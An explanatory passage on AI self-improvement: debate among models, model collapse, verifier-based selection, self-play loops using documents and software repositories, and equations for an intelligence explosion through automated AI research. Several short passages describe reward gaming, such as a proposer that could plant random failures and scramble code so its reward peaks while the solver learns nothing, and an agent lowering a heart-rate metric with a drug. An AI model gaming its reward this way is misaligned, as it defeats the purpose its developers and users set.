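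In the shipwreck example, every report was true and each model could work out what the others' reports ruled out. Real models often contradict each other, and the group may be unable to tell which is right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared mixed teams of models with teams made up of copies of one model. In six of eight tests, the mixed team did worse than the better team of copies. On hard school mathematics, a team of Qwen copies scored 58.8%, while a mixed team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7%. On hard exam questions, the share that at least one member of the Qwen and Llama team answered correctly fell from 74.7% to 65.0% during debate, as some members switched from correct answers to wrong ones. When the members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the share rose to 81.3%.

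The results vary. A team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on the same mathematics, while teams made up of copies of just one of them scored 39.3% and 20.7%. But *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) finds that most mixed teams score between the worst and the best teams of copies. The most careful comparison is probably *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which tested 230 mixed teams of small models and gave debate and voting the same budget. Pooling the models' votes often beat a team's best member by a wide margin, and debate brought no further improvement. So mixing models can help a good deal, as the shipwreck example suggests, but today's models gain little from talking to one another.

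### The comparison with human culture

People became far more capable by teaching one another, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models lack an equivalent. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that nobody had yet convincingly made two powerful ideas work. One is culture, a growing stock of knowledge that models keep for their own purposes. He imagined a model writing a book that would inspire or shock other models when they read it. The other is self-play, in which a proposer sets increasingly hard problems for a solver.

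Absolute Zero and R-Zero had already appeared when Karpathy also said that no one had done this kind of self-play yet. R-Zero's early decline fits his milder claim that nobody had done it convincingly. He blamed the models' immaturity, calling them "savant kids" with perfect memories and little understanding of what they are doing.

Patel put the opposite case. People had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but took some 50,000 years to reach farming, perhaps because they first had to build a culture that could accumulate knowledge. Models don't have to build one, he suggested, since they can train on the same texts and on one another. But Karpathy's doubt is about whether models can add to a body of knowledge, which is different from inheriting one.

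Ilya Sutskever, who finds competitive self-play too narrow, also doubted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that exact copies of himself would add much, because a researcher wants colleagues who think differently. He blames the sameness of current models on their shared training text. He hopes competition could make them more varied, because an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try something else.

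Ordinary debate reduces variety. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), it produced a narrower range of creative work than voting did, even among models from five different families. This doesn't refute Sutskever, because he proposes rewarding models for being different, while debate pushes them to reconcile their answers. The specialised copies that Subramaniam and colleagues trained show that a loop can preserve variety if its designers plan for it.

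Sceptics compare a closed group of models with an isolated group of people. After a year of noughts and crosses, the group would play like everyone else, because the rules show who lost. But it would develop its own dialect, because a new expression works as long as everyone in the group understands it. Its opinions might drift too. Psychologists have found that people who already lean one way often lean further after discussing the matter with each other, partly because most of the arguments they hear favour that side. They call this *group polarisation*.

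The dialect is the smaller worry because it would make models harder to understand without making them wrong, and developers can penalise a model for moving too far from its original way of writing. Polarisation is closer to what happens when models train on their own votes. But the comparison assumes that everyone brings the same arguments, and the models had different reports about the shipwreck. It also fits mathematics badly, because a single counterexample can overturn a unanimous opinion.

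People have always had contact with the world, so human culture doesn't show that a group can correct such errors through discussion alone. Ptolemy wrote treatises on both astronomy and astrology that scholars studied and argued over for more than a thousand years. Only astronomy became accurate, because astronomers could check whether eclipses came when predicted, while astrologers made forecasts too vague for most outcomes to disprove. Karpathy touched on this dependence on the world when he told Patel that human intelligence had "stuff to work with", whereas a dolphin can't make fire.

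Models could build up a library for one another in the same way on subjects where they can run the code or check the proof. On other subjects, a later model couldn't tell a mistaken book from a sound one and would learn from both.

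## Models trained on copies of their own output

Suppose each model trains on everything its predecessor wrote, including the mistakes, and then writes the training text for its successor. No vote, judge or program selects the better text, and each model is trained only to reproduce what it received. Zenil and colleagues showed that the best possible successor is then an exact copy of its predecessor. In practice the copies get worse, a decline researchers call *model collapse*.

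### How the copies get worse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write a continuation of each, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process.

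Each generation was tested on real articles by measuring its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain about what comes next. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before it trained on the articles and 34 afterwards. Later generations, which saw none of the original articles, were 20 to 28 points worse than that, but they still predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before training.

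The models' text deteriorated more visibly. The researchers gave the models a passage about who designed medieval parish churches and had them continue it. The first model wrote muddled sentences about church architecture. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Over the generations, the models produced more of the text that the first model rated most probable, and unusual content disappeared. As their errors built up, they also began to produce some text that the first model would hardly ever have written. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

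The experiment probably exaggerates the speed of the loss. The models wrote their text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, so each round discarded unusual text by design. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, the decline was minor.

### Why even a perfect fit loses variety

Even a good model can collapse. Suppose we draw *n* samples from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then fit a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The fitted mean is the samples' average, *x̄*, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from *x̄*. We then draw *n* new samples from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones, and repeat.

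The fitted variance is too small on average, because *x̄* lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. For any set of samples,

Σ(*xᵢ* − *μ*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² + *n*(*x̄* − *μ*)².

The left side averages *nσ*². The last term averages *σ*², because the average of *n* samples has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)*σ*² for the middle term, and dividing by *n* gives an expected fitted variance of (1 − 1/*n*)*σ*². The next round shrinks this smaller variance by the same factor, so after *t* rounds the expected variance is

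(1 − 1/*n*)^*t* · *σ*².

With 100 samples, each round loses 1% on average. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the variance is left, or about 37%.

Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by *n* − 1. This keeps the expected variance at *σ*², but the curve still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors is usually less than 1. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original amount. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up, but with 100 samples, half of all runs have lost about 64% or more of their variance after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

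Collapse can take a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%.

Rare content is lost much more easily. If a word occurs once in a large body of text, a new sample of the same size has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only counts words will then never produce it again. By the formula of Suresh and colleagues, such a word has about a 4% chance of surviving 50 rounds, while a word that occurs 100 times has about a 98% chance. Unusual facts and arguments are presumably lost just as easily as rare words.

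### Keeping the original data

These calculations assume that each generation throws away the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding that data with keeping it, using series of small language models trained on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the prediction error rose. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the error stayed level or fell slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the remedy required keeping the first dataset but did not require that a human had written it.

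They explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Let *E* be the first model's error. If new data replace old, the error after *t* generations is *tE*. If the data accumulate, it is

*E* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds *π*²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*. Generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the pile, so its noise moves the fit only 1/*i* as far, and the error depends on the square of that distance. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation. A growing pile of purely synthetic data isn't enough, because the error then rises without limit, though slowly.

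Keeping the original data therefore prevents collapse, but in this formula no later model is better than the first. In a test with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and later models no longer generated details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that the final model in such a series does worse than one trained only on real data.

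Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as an error that grows without limit. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that others define it as a loss of variety, which would make the missing glasses a mild case.

### Selecting which answers to copy

Even a closed loop can use a stored dataset to protect against forgetting, since the dataset adds nothing new after the start. For the model to improve, the loop also needs a way to favour the model's better output. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) compared the same loop with and without selection. In each of five rounds, Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, answered 7,000 school mathematics problems and then trained on its answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

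| Training data | New problems | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 21.9 | 21.0 | 62.6 |
| All its own answers | 15.3 | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Only its correct answers | 37.1 | 49.7 | 72.8 |
| Its correct answers, plus extra answers to problems it failed | 44.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9 | 37.0 | 74.4 |

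An answer key identified the correct answers. The extra answers came from a copy of the starting model, which concentrated a fixed number of attempts on the failed problems. If all its attempts at a problem failed, it passed on a wrong answer.

Amin and colleagues also prove that a very inaccurate source of extra answers can be enough if the loop can check its own answers perfectly. If 1% of the extra answers are right, their bound guarantees at least 95% accuracy on the training problems after about 570 rounds. But the source must get 1% right on any set of problems, even one that contains only the hardest, which may be difficult.

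### How good the verifier must be

A verifier can make many mistakes and still help. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of its answers wrong, and the verifier keeps a share *φ* of the right answers and a share *ψ* of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones among those it keeps if (1 − *p*)*φ* is greater than *pψ*, which is the same as

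*p* < *p*\* = 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*).

In the paper's idealised setting, with unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept answers becomes perfect if *p* is below *p*\* and gets everything wrong if *p* is above it. With no selection, *φ* and *ψ* are equal and *p*\* is one half. Suppose the original model is wrong 70% of the time, but the verifier keeps 90% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones. Then *p*\* is 0.75, so the new model becomes perfect. Out of every 100 answers, the verifier keeps 27 right ones and 21 wrong ones, so most of the training data is correct.

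Feng and colleagues then trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard task in linear algebra. It was accurate to within 1% on about 20% of problems. A new network trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the first, but keeping only the right answers nearly doubled accuracy. The break-even point was a *p*\* of about 0.65, which here means a verifier that keeps every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones, so roughly two thirds of the answers it keeps are wrong. The theorem predicted a break-even point near the network's error rate of 0.80. The actual point was lower, perhaps because the wrong answers were scattered over many values.

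The network couldn't do this selection itself. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right for 60.4% of problems, but its first choice was right for only 19.2%.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, although Llama-3 writes better summaries. Llama-2 selected its own summaries better, and a model trained on its selection outperformed the original. But the researchers attribute this gain to a larger pool of news articles than Llama-2 had trained on, so the loop had received new material.

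### Where repeated selection leads

A verifier that helps at first may do harm over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for linear regression that repeated selection can draw a model towards the verifier's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 6 and halves its distance to 11 in each round. It moves to 8.5, 9.75, 10.4 and 10.7. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. With a stricter verifier, the model approaches the verifier's estimate faster but still converges to it.

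Researchers also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. A verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for the next round of training. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality for which lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. The verifier's choices had passed on some of what it learned from the real digits that the generator wasn't trained on. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined.

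*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) considers an unbiased verifier, which accepts any answer within a set distance of the truth. The model's initial error then shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, as long as that distance is small compared with the random variation in the answers. Some variation is necessary because if a model's answers are always exactly 2 too high, a strict verifier rejects them all, but if they vary, a few will land near the truth. Too much variation adds error, though. When training adjusts only some of the weights, an overly strict verifier can also do harm by leaving too few answers to learn from.

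### What this means for self-play

Model collapse rules out an intelligence explosion by copying alone, but it is weak evidence against self-play with a reliable check. Models that only copy their own recent output get worse, but AlphaGo Zero, which trained only on its own recent games, improved because of its search and the rules of Go. Yi and colleagues' result is more relevant to loops that use a fixed model as the judge, such as the version of J-Zero whose gains levelled off after three rounds.

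Even a reliable check doesn't guarantee that the outputs cover the full range of cases, and selection can narrow them further. The verifier of handwritten digits disproportionately rejected the kinds that were harder to generate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can accelerate collapse.

Amin and colleagues' results on 374 programming problems show that even a perfect filter may do little to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Training the model only on its correct programs raised its single-attempt success rate from 22.7% to 62.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 69.8% to 69.0%. Training on all its programs cut that share to 39.6%. Adding answers from extra attempts at the failed problems to the correct programs raised it to 84.0%. On new problems, however, the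 two selective methods scored almost the same, 32.0% and 32.8%, perhaps because the model had so few problems to train on.

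## Self-play supplied with outside documents and code

If a loop of language models stalls because it runs out of new things to learn, outside material should keep it going. Two research teams led from Meta tried this in 2025. One gave the proposer a collection of web documents, and the other gave it real software.

### Questions written from a hidden document

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, trained a single language model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens and writes a question whose answer it takes from the passage. The solver has the same weights but doesn't see the passage. It attempts the question eight times and earns 1 for each answer that matches the proposer's and 0 for each that doesn't. If *p* is the share of matching answers, the proposer earns

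*r* = exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

This is 1 when four of the eight answers match and falls as more match, to 0.82 for six, 0.37 for seven and 0.04 for all eight. It falls in the same way when fewer than four match.

One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance to the Sun. After 50 rounds of training, the proposer used it to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. After 480 rounds, it wrote a question about an alien planet whose star and moon have the same diameters as the Sun and our Moon. The moon orbits at 374,000 kilometres and exactly covers the star during an eclipse, and the solver has to find the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million kilometres. An early version of the solver guessed that stars might be 1,000 times farther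 away than moons, while a later version set up the proportion and solved it.

### What the documents added

Liu, Jin and colleagues used 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general. They tested four models on seven mathematics benchmarks and four general ones, and reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero for comparison. They also tried a proposer with 32 billion weights that read the same documents but didn't learn. The table gives the average score over the eleven benchmarks.

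| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Documents, fixed large proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored between 2.2 and 4.2 points higher than the better of the two loops without documents. R-Zero got worse after five rounds, so it was scored at its best point, which worked in its favor.

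Those loops differ from SPICE in other ways too, so the most direct test compares SPICE with and without its documents. In this test, the smaller Qwen model rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without them. Self-play without documents therefore produced about three fifths of the gain achieved with them.

Documents alone were also not enough. With three of the four models, the fixed large proposer, which had documents, did no better than the better of the two loops without them. Training the proposer alongside the solver seems to matter about as much as giving it documents.

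Someone should repeat these experiments, because the published scores contain odd coincidences. In 19 of 44 cases, SPICE's score on a benchmark equals the best score in the other columns to the first decimal place, which is more often than one would expect. A version of SPICE that used Absolute Zero's reward matches Absolute Zero on all eleven scores. The direction of the result is plausible, but I would not rely on the size of the advantage.

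### Fresh content and anchored answers

Liu, Jin and colleagues argue that closed loops stall partly because the proposer and solver know the same things. The proposer can therefore ask few questions that test the solver, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. A document that only the proposer can see gives it information the solver lacks.

The other problem is that mistakes build up when models train on answers nobody has checked. SPICE limits this by basing the reference answer on a document. If the document gives the pressure 100 metres underwater as 11 times the pressure at the surface, the solver gets no reward for answering 1,000 times, even if all eight of its attempts agree. The reference answer can still be wrong if the proposer misreads the passage or the passage itself is wrong, and SPICE has no separate check for either.

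Removing the documents removes both the fresh content and the better check, so that test can't separate their effects. Comparisons with other loops suggest that fresh content matters more. Absolute Zero, which has a perfect check but no fresh content, averaged only 0.6 points more over the four models than R-Zero, which has neither. SPICE averaged 3.2 points more than Absolute Zero. However, Absolute Zero also practises only on code, which may limit its gains elsewhere.

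The gains depended heavily on the subject of the documents. With mathematical documents alone, the smaller Qwen model's average score rose from 40.3 to 53.4 on mathematics but only from 27.9 to 29.8 on general questions. With general documents alone, its average rose to 44.4 on mathematics and 37.0 on general questions.

The model probably didn't learn many new facts from the documents. If the answer to a question is an obscure name the solver has never seen, all eight attempts will fail, so the solver learns nothing and the proposer gets almost no reward. The reward therefore favours questions about things the solver has already partly learned. Multiple-choice questions are an exception, because a solver that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, and training can then reinforce the correct option.

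### Planting bugs in real software

Absolute Zero learns from a Python interpreter alone. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person in that situation could master every detail of Python but would never discover what programmers have learned from building real software. So they gave their self-play loop real repositories, which hold a project's code, tests and change history.

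A single model with 32 billion weights acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, and breaks the program, for example by deleting code from several files. It then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it receives the broken program and the missing test lines, and gets a reward of 1 if its repair passes every test and −1 otherwise. Before scoring the repair, the system restores the original test files so the solver can't pass by changing them. It also deletes the project's history so the solver can't look up the old code.

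A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix. These bugs look more like the mistakes programmers make than a large missing section of code does.

The proposer loses 1 point for an invalid bug and 0.8 points if all or none of the solver's eight attempts succeed. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8*s* points, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. For example, it earns 0.775 points for a bug repaired in one of the eight attempts and 0.1 points for a bug repaired in four.

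Like Absolute Zero's reward, this formula seems to favour tasks that the solver almost always fails, but with only eight attempts such bugs are risky. If each attempt has a 5% chance, all eight will fail about two thirds of the time. For a chance *p*, the proposer's average reward on a valid bug is

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸,

which is highest when *p* is about 0.26.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The solver had practised only on bugs specified by tests, but the benchmark problems are described in English, so its skill carried over to a different kind of request.

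Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same repositories using issues written or curated by people, with matching tests. The self-play model scored higher than this one on both benchmarks throughout training. They estimate the measurement error on SWE-bench Verified at about two points, so a small lead at any one moment could be noise. A lead that persists is better evidence, though successive versions of a model are too similar to count as independent tests.

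### What the repositories contributed

This comparison shows that a model can make better exercises from a repository than people had, at least for this model. It doesn't show how much the repositories added, because both methods used them. The loop didn't use human-written issues, but it still relied heavily on human work, since people had written the working code that the solver tries to recover and the tests that define what "working" means.

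Some other experiments suggest that this work mattered. When Wei and colleagues only asked the proposer to introduce a bug, it made trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver improved least. Deleting large pieces of code worked better. The best method also let the proposer undo past changes recorded in the project's history, which gave it access to bugs that programmers had once fixed. Training on just the 23 repositories used in the benchmarks did not beat training on a larger set of other repositories. The researchers suspect that 23 projects offered too little variety.

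A fixed collection of bugs from early self-play was less useful than a proposer that kept learning. Rewarding the proposer only for making valid bugs worked almost as well as also rewarding it based on how often the solver succeeded. Wei and colleagues think the success rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from it. Because both roles share weights, the proposer improves with the solver anyway.

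How far the gains could go is unknown because training became unstable when it ran longer. The model began to produce gibberish, so the experiment ended before any natural limit was found.

### When a better proposer stops the learning

In Go, more self-play should bring a program closer to the best strategy. But Wei and colleagues argue that in a game between a proposer and a solver, the proposer's best strategy can prevent the solver from learning anything.

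Suppose the proposer adds code that makes the program fail at random 74% of the time, then scrambles the whole repository so the solver can't find that code. The solver succeeds on 26% of attempts whatever it does. The proposer gets its best possible average reward, and the solver has nothing to learn. A rule against random behaviour wouldn't prevent this, because the program could instead use a random-looking number computed from the text of the solver's repair.

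Absolute Zero's reward also lets the proposer keep setting one kind of tedious task. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, for example, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves, until the numbers are too long for the solver to multiply.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Position*, the slides for a conference talk, that these loops aren't real self-play, because the two roles aren't direct opponents like the players in a board game. They say the process is closer to a self-generated curriculum.

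As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose something short of full self-play, in which the proposer bases its tasks on a large and varied collection of real material and is kept from moving far from its original instructions. They also doubt that self-play can improve models' use of human language, because a private code may work better for the models. When they tried to have the model describe its bugs in English, the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense and became nearly identical.

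### Three requirements for lasting improvement

Liu, Qi and colleagues found that a self-play loop like Absolute Zero's deteriorated in their experiments. They argue that outside material is one of three things a loop needs to last.

It also needs roles that differ in difficulty but improve together. Where setting and marking a problem is easier than solving it, as with factoring, a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The solver's progress must then be used to improve the proposer and verifier, or the questions will become too easy and the marks unreliable. Reinforcement learning can train the solver, but there is no dependable method for using its progress to improve the other two. One option is to take a good solution from the improved solver and write a question that it answers. In some fields, solving a problem may be easier than setting and marking it. Liu, Qi and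 colleagues suggest health care as an example, presumably because it is easier to give advice than to tell whether it was good.

The loop's capacity also has to grow, through more weights, longer reasoning or both. If the proposer starts writing problems that take 50 steps but the solver has to stop after 30, the solver fails because of the limit, and marking its answers wrong doesn't teach it how to solve the problems. A model with too few weights may also be unable to store new patterns. Most loops keep both the number of weights and the reasoning limit fixed.

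Finally, the loop has to actively look for information. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that with a fixed collection of documents, such as the one in SPICE, self-play eventually becomes repeated training on that collection. They want the proposer to examine the solver's mistakes, search for relevant material, and write tasks that depend on it. For example, if the solver keeps confusing two medical conditions, the proposer could find two articles about them that seem to contradict each other and ask the solver to explain the conflict.

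These are sensible responses to known failures, but nobody has shown that all three are necessary, and Liu, Qi and colleagues haven't built a system with them. AlphaZero improved enormously with a network of fixed size and no outside information. The requirements are more convincing for open-ended subjects, which have no short list of rules to master. But the authors admit that they can close the gap between the roles only when answers are easy to check. Active search also requires a model to identify gaps in its knowledge and turn them into queries, which they call an inherently difficult research problem.

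### Learning from consequences

Documents mostly record what somebody already knows. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

They distinguish between judging an action in advance and measuring what it does. An expert can read a cake recipe and predict whether the cake will be good, or somebody can bake the cake and taste it. An agent trained only on the expert's predictions can't discover that a recipe the expert dislikes is delicious. The taster's opinion also comes from a person, but it is based on the actual cake.

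AI systems could learn from many real-world measurements, including exam scores, energy use and heart rates. Silver and Sutton sketch an approach in which a user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would combine measurements of sleep, steps and heart rate into a reward. The network would later adjust how it combines them based on how satisfied the user was, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

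The correction is essential because a measurement can be as misleading as a judge. An agent rewarded for lowering someone's resting heart rate could recommend a drug that slows the heart, which would improve the number immediately but might make the person feel worse.

Silver and Sutton use a historical example to argue that agents should test their ideas against the world. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. Without such tests, they write, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

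That seems right for physics, but one of Silver and Sutton's main examples supports a different conclusion. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They call this experience. Under the definitions used here, the checker was a fixed part of the loop and no outside signal entered, so AlphaProof shows how much a system can do without an outside signal.

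### How much outside signal is enough?

A self-play loop doesn't need much outside data if that data contains information the models couldn't work out themselves. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits. If each of SPICE's 20,000 documents supplied three such questions, all the answers together would carry at most 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, about as much as 2,500 words of plain text. The questions themselves may convey more.

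An AI that can search the web and run its own tests has a good supply of outside information for many purposes. Running code needs little more than computing power, and the web holds far more facts than one model remembers. But similar models will have written some web pages, and if those pages agree with the AI's answers, that is poor evidence that either is right.

Facts that nobody has recorded take longer to obtain. In the bug-planting loop, a set of tests has to finish within 90 seconds, so a computer could run it about 700,000 times during a two-year drug trial. Automated laboratories may speed up some experiments, but they can't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes two years to appear. An AI trained this way has plenty of outside signals for fixing software, but in medicine it could spend most of its time waiting for them.

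Even in software, outside material is more limited than it seems. The repositories came with tests that reflected what people wanted from the programs. An AI that writes an entirely new program has to write the tests too, so if it misunderstands the request, the program can pass every test and the mistake can go unnoticed until a user complains.

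## Automated AI research: from self-improvement to an intelligence explosion

Most current forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on AI systems doing AI research, not on a closed loop. The systems would propose changes to how developers build and train models, run experiments, and keep the changes that work. Each improved model would then help to produce the next.

Suppose a model wants to test a new learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. It can train one small network with the old rate and another with the new one, then compare how well they predict text that neither has seen. This shows which rate works better in a few hours and needs only computing power. Copies of the model could debate the question for years without settling it, because nobody understands neural networks well enough to work out the answer in advance.

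Such an experiment could in principle take place inside a closed loop. If the training text and the test are there from the start, the result can be computed from them, just as the winner of a game of Go can be worked out from the moves and the rules. But the process forecasters have in mind is open in practice, because AI companies also buy new data, learn from their customers, install faster chips and employ people who decide what to try next.

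### How strong the feedback has to be

Whether this process explodes depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. A simple model is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^*p*,

where *A* is the ability of AI systems, *c* is a constant, and *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. At twice the ability, the next doubling has twice as far to go, but progress is 2^*p* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before.

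Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *p* is ½, the second takes about 17 months and the third two years, so growth continues but is slower than exponential. If *p* is 1, every doubling takes a year, which is exponential growth. If *p* is 2, the doublings take twelve, six, three months and so on, and *A* passes every finite level within two years. Any *p* above 1 has the same effect, though it may take longer. If *p* is 1.2, it takes just under eight years.

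In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The equation would stop being accurate before then, just as bacteria stop growing exponentially once they run short of food. But it might hold long enough for ability to rise enormously.

In the simplest loop with a ceiling, d*A*/d*t* = *c*(*M* − *A*), where *A* is ability and *M* is the ceiling, so progress slows as ability rises. Loops in which models grade their own answers seem to work roughly like this. The power-law returns from self-play on programs also shrink unless computing power keeps multiplying.

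### What raises and lowers *p*

Better AI researchers raise *p*, and harder research problems lower it. Ord explains the balance with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for technological progress in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 1 − *β*, so growth is always slower than exponential.

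Now suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let *A* be the efficiency with which they use computing power. The number of AI researchers is then *L* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is the computing power available to run them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

*p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*,

which is above 1 only if *λ* is larger than *β*.

If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research about 1.6 times as fast. If *β* is 0.5, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas divides the growth rate by about 1.4, so the growth rate still rises by about 15% with each doubling of efficiency. If *β* is 1, it divides the growth rate by 2, so the growth rate falls by about 19%. Growth can therefore slow down even when AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* against Good, who thought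 an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Ideas get harder to find. For example, continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite this estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind, but argue that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than people. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently it is used, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

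But those researchers need experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If ten times as many AI researchers share the same machines, each can run only a tenth as many, so the researchers have to choose their experiments much better. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments was inconclusive.

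Small experiments may not be enough, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which the efficiency of early training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A test on a small model can therefore miss a change that would help a large one. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays fixed, ability cannot exceed *T*², however good the algorithms become.

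Companies can use the money that better models earn to buy more computing power, which adds another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower. It also depends on people outside the company, who can refuse to have a data centre near them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

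### Why the length of each round matters

The equation for *p* above 1 assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. But developers have to train a new model before it can help with research, which can take months. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*, and shows that this delay changes the kind of explosion that is possible.

Suppose the first generation of AI systems has an ability of 1, and each later generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus its square. The first six generations then have abilities of 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each new generation takes a year, ability rises more than three-million-fold in five years but remains finite. The corresponding continuous equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², reaches infinity after one year.

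Ability can become infinite in finite time only if the generations get shorter fast enough. Generations of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year and so on never total more than two years, whereas the total for generations of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on grows without limit. Since no company can train a new AI system in zero time, Ord thinks a literal singularity is less likely than earlier models implied. But growth can still be far faster than exponential without a singularity.

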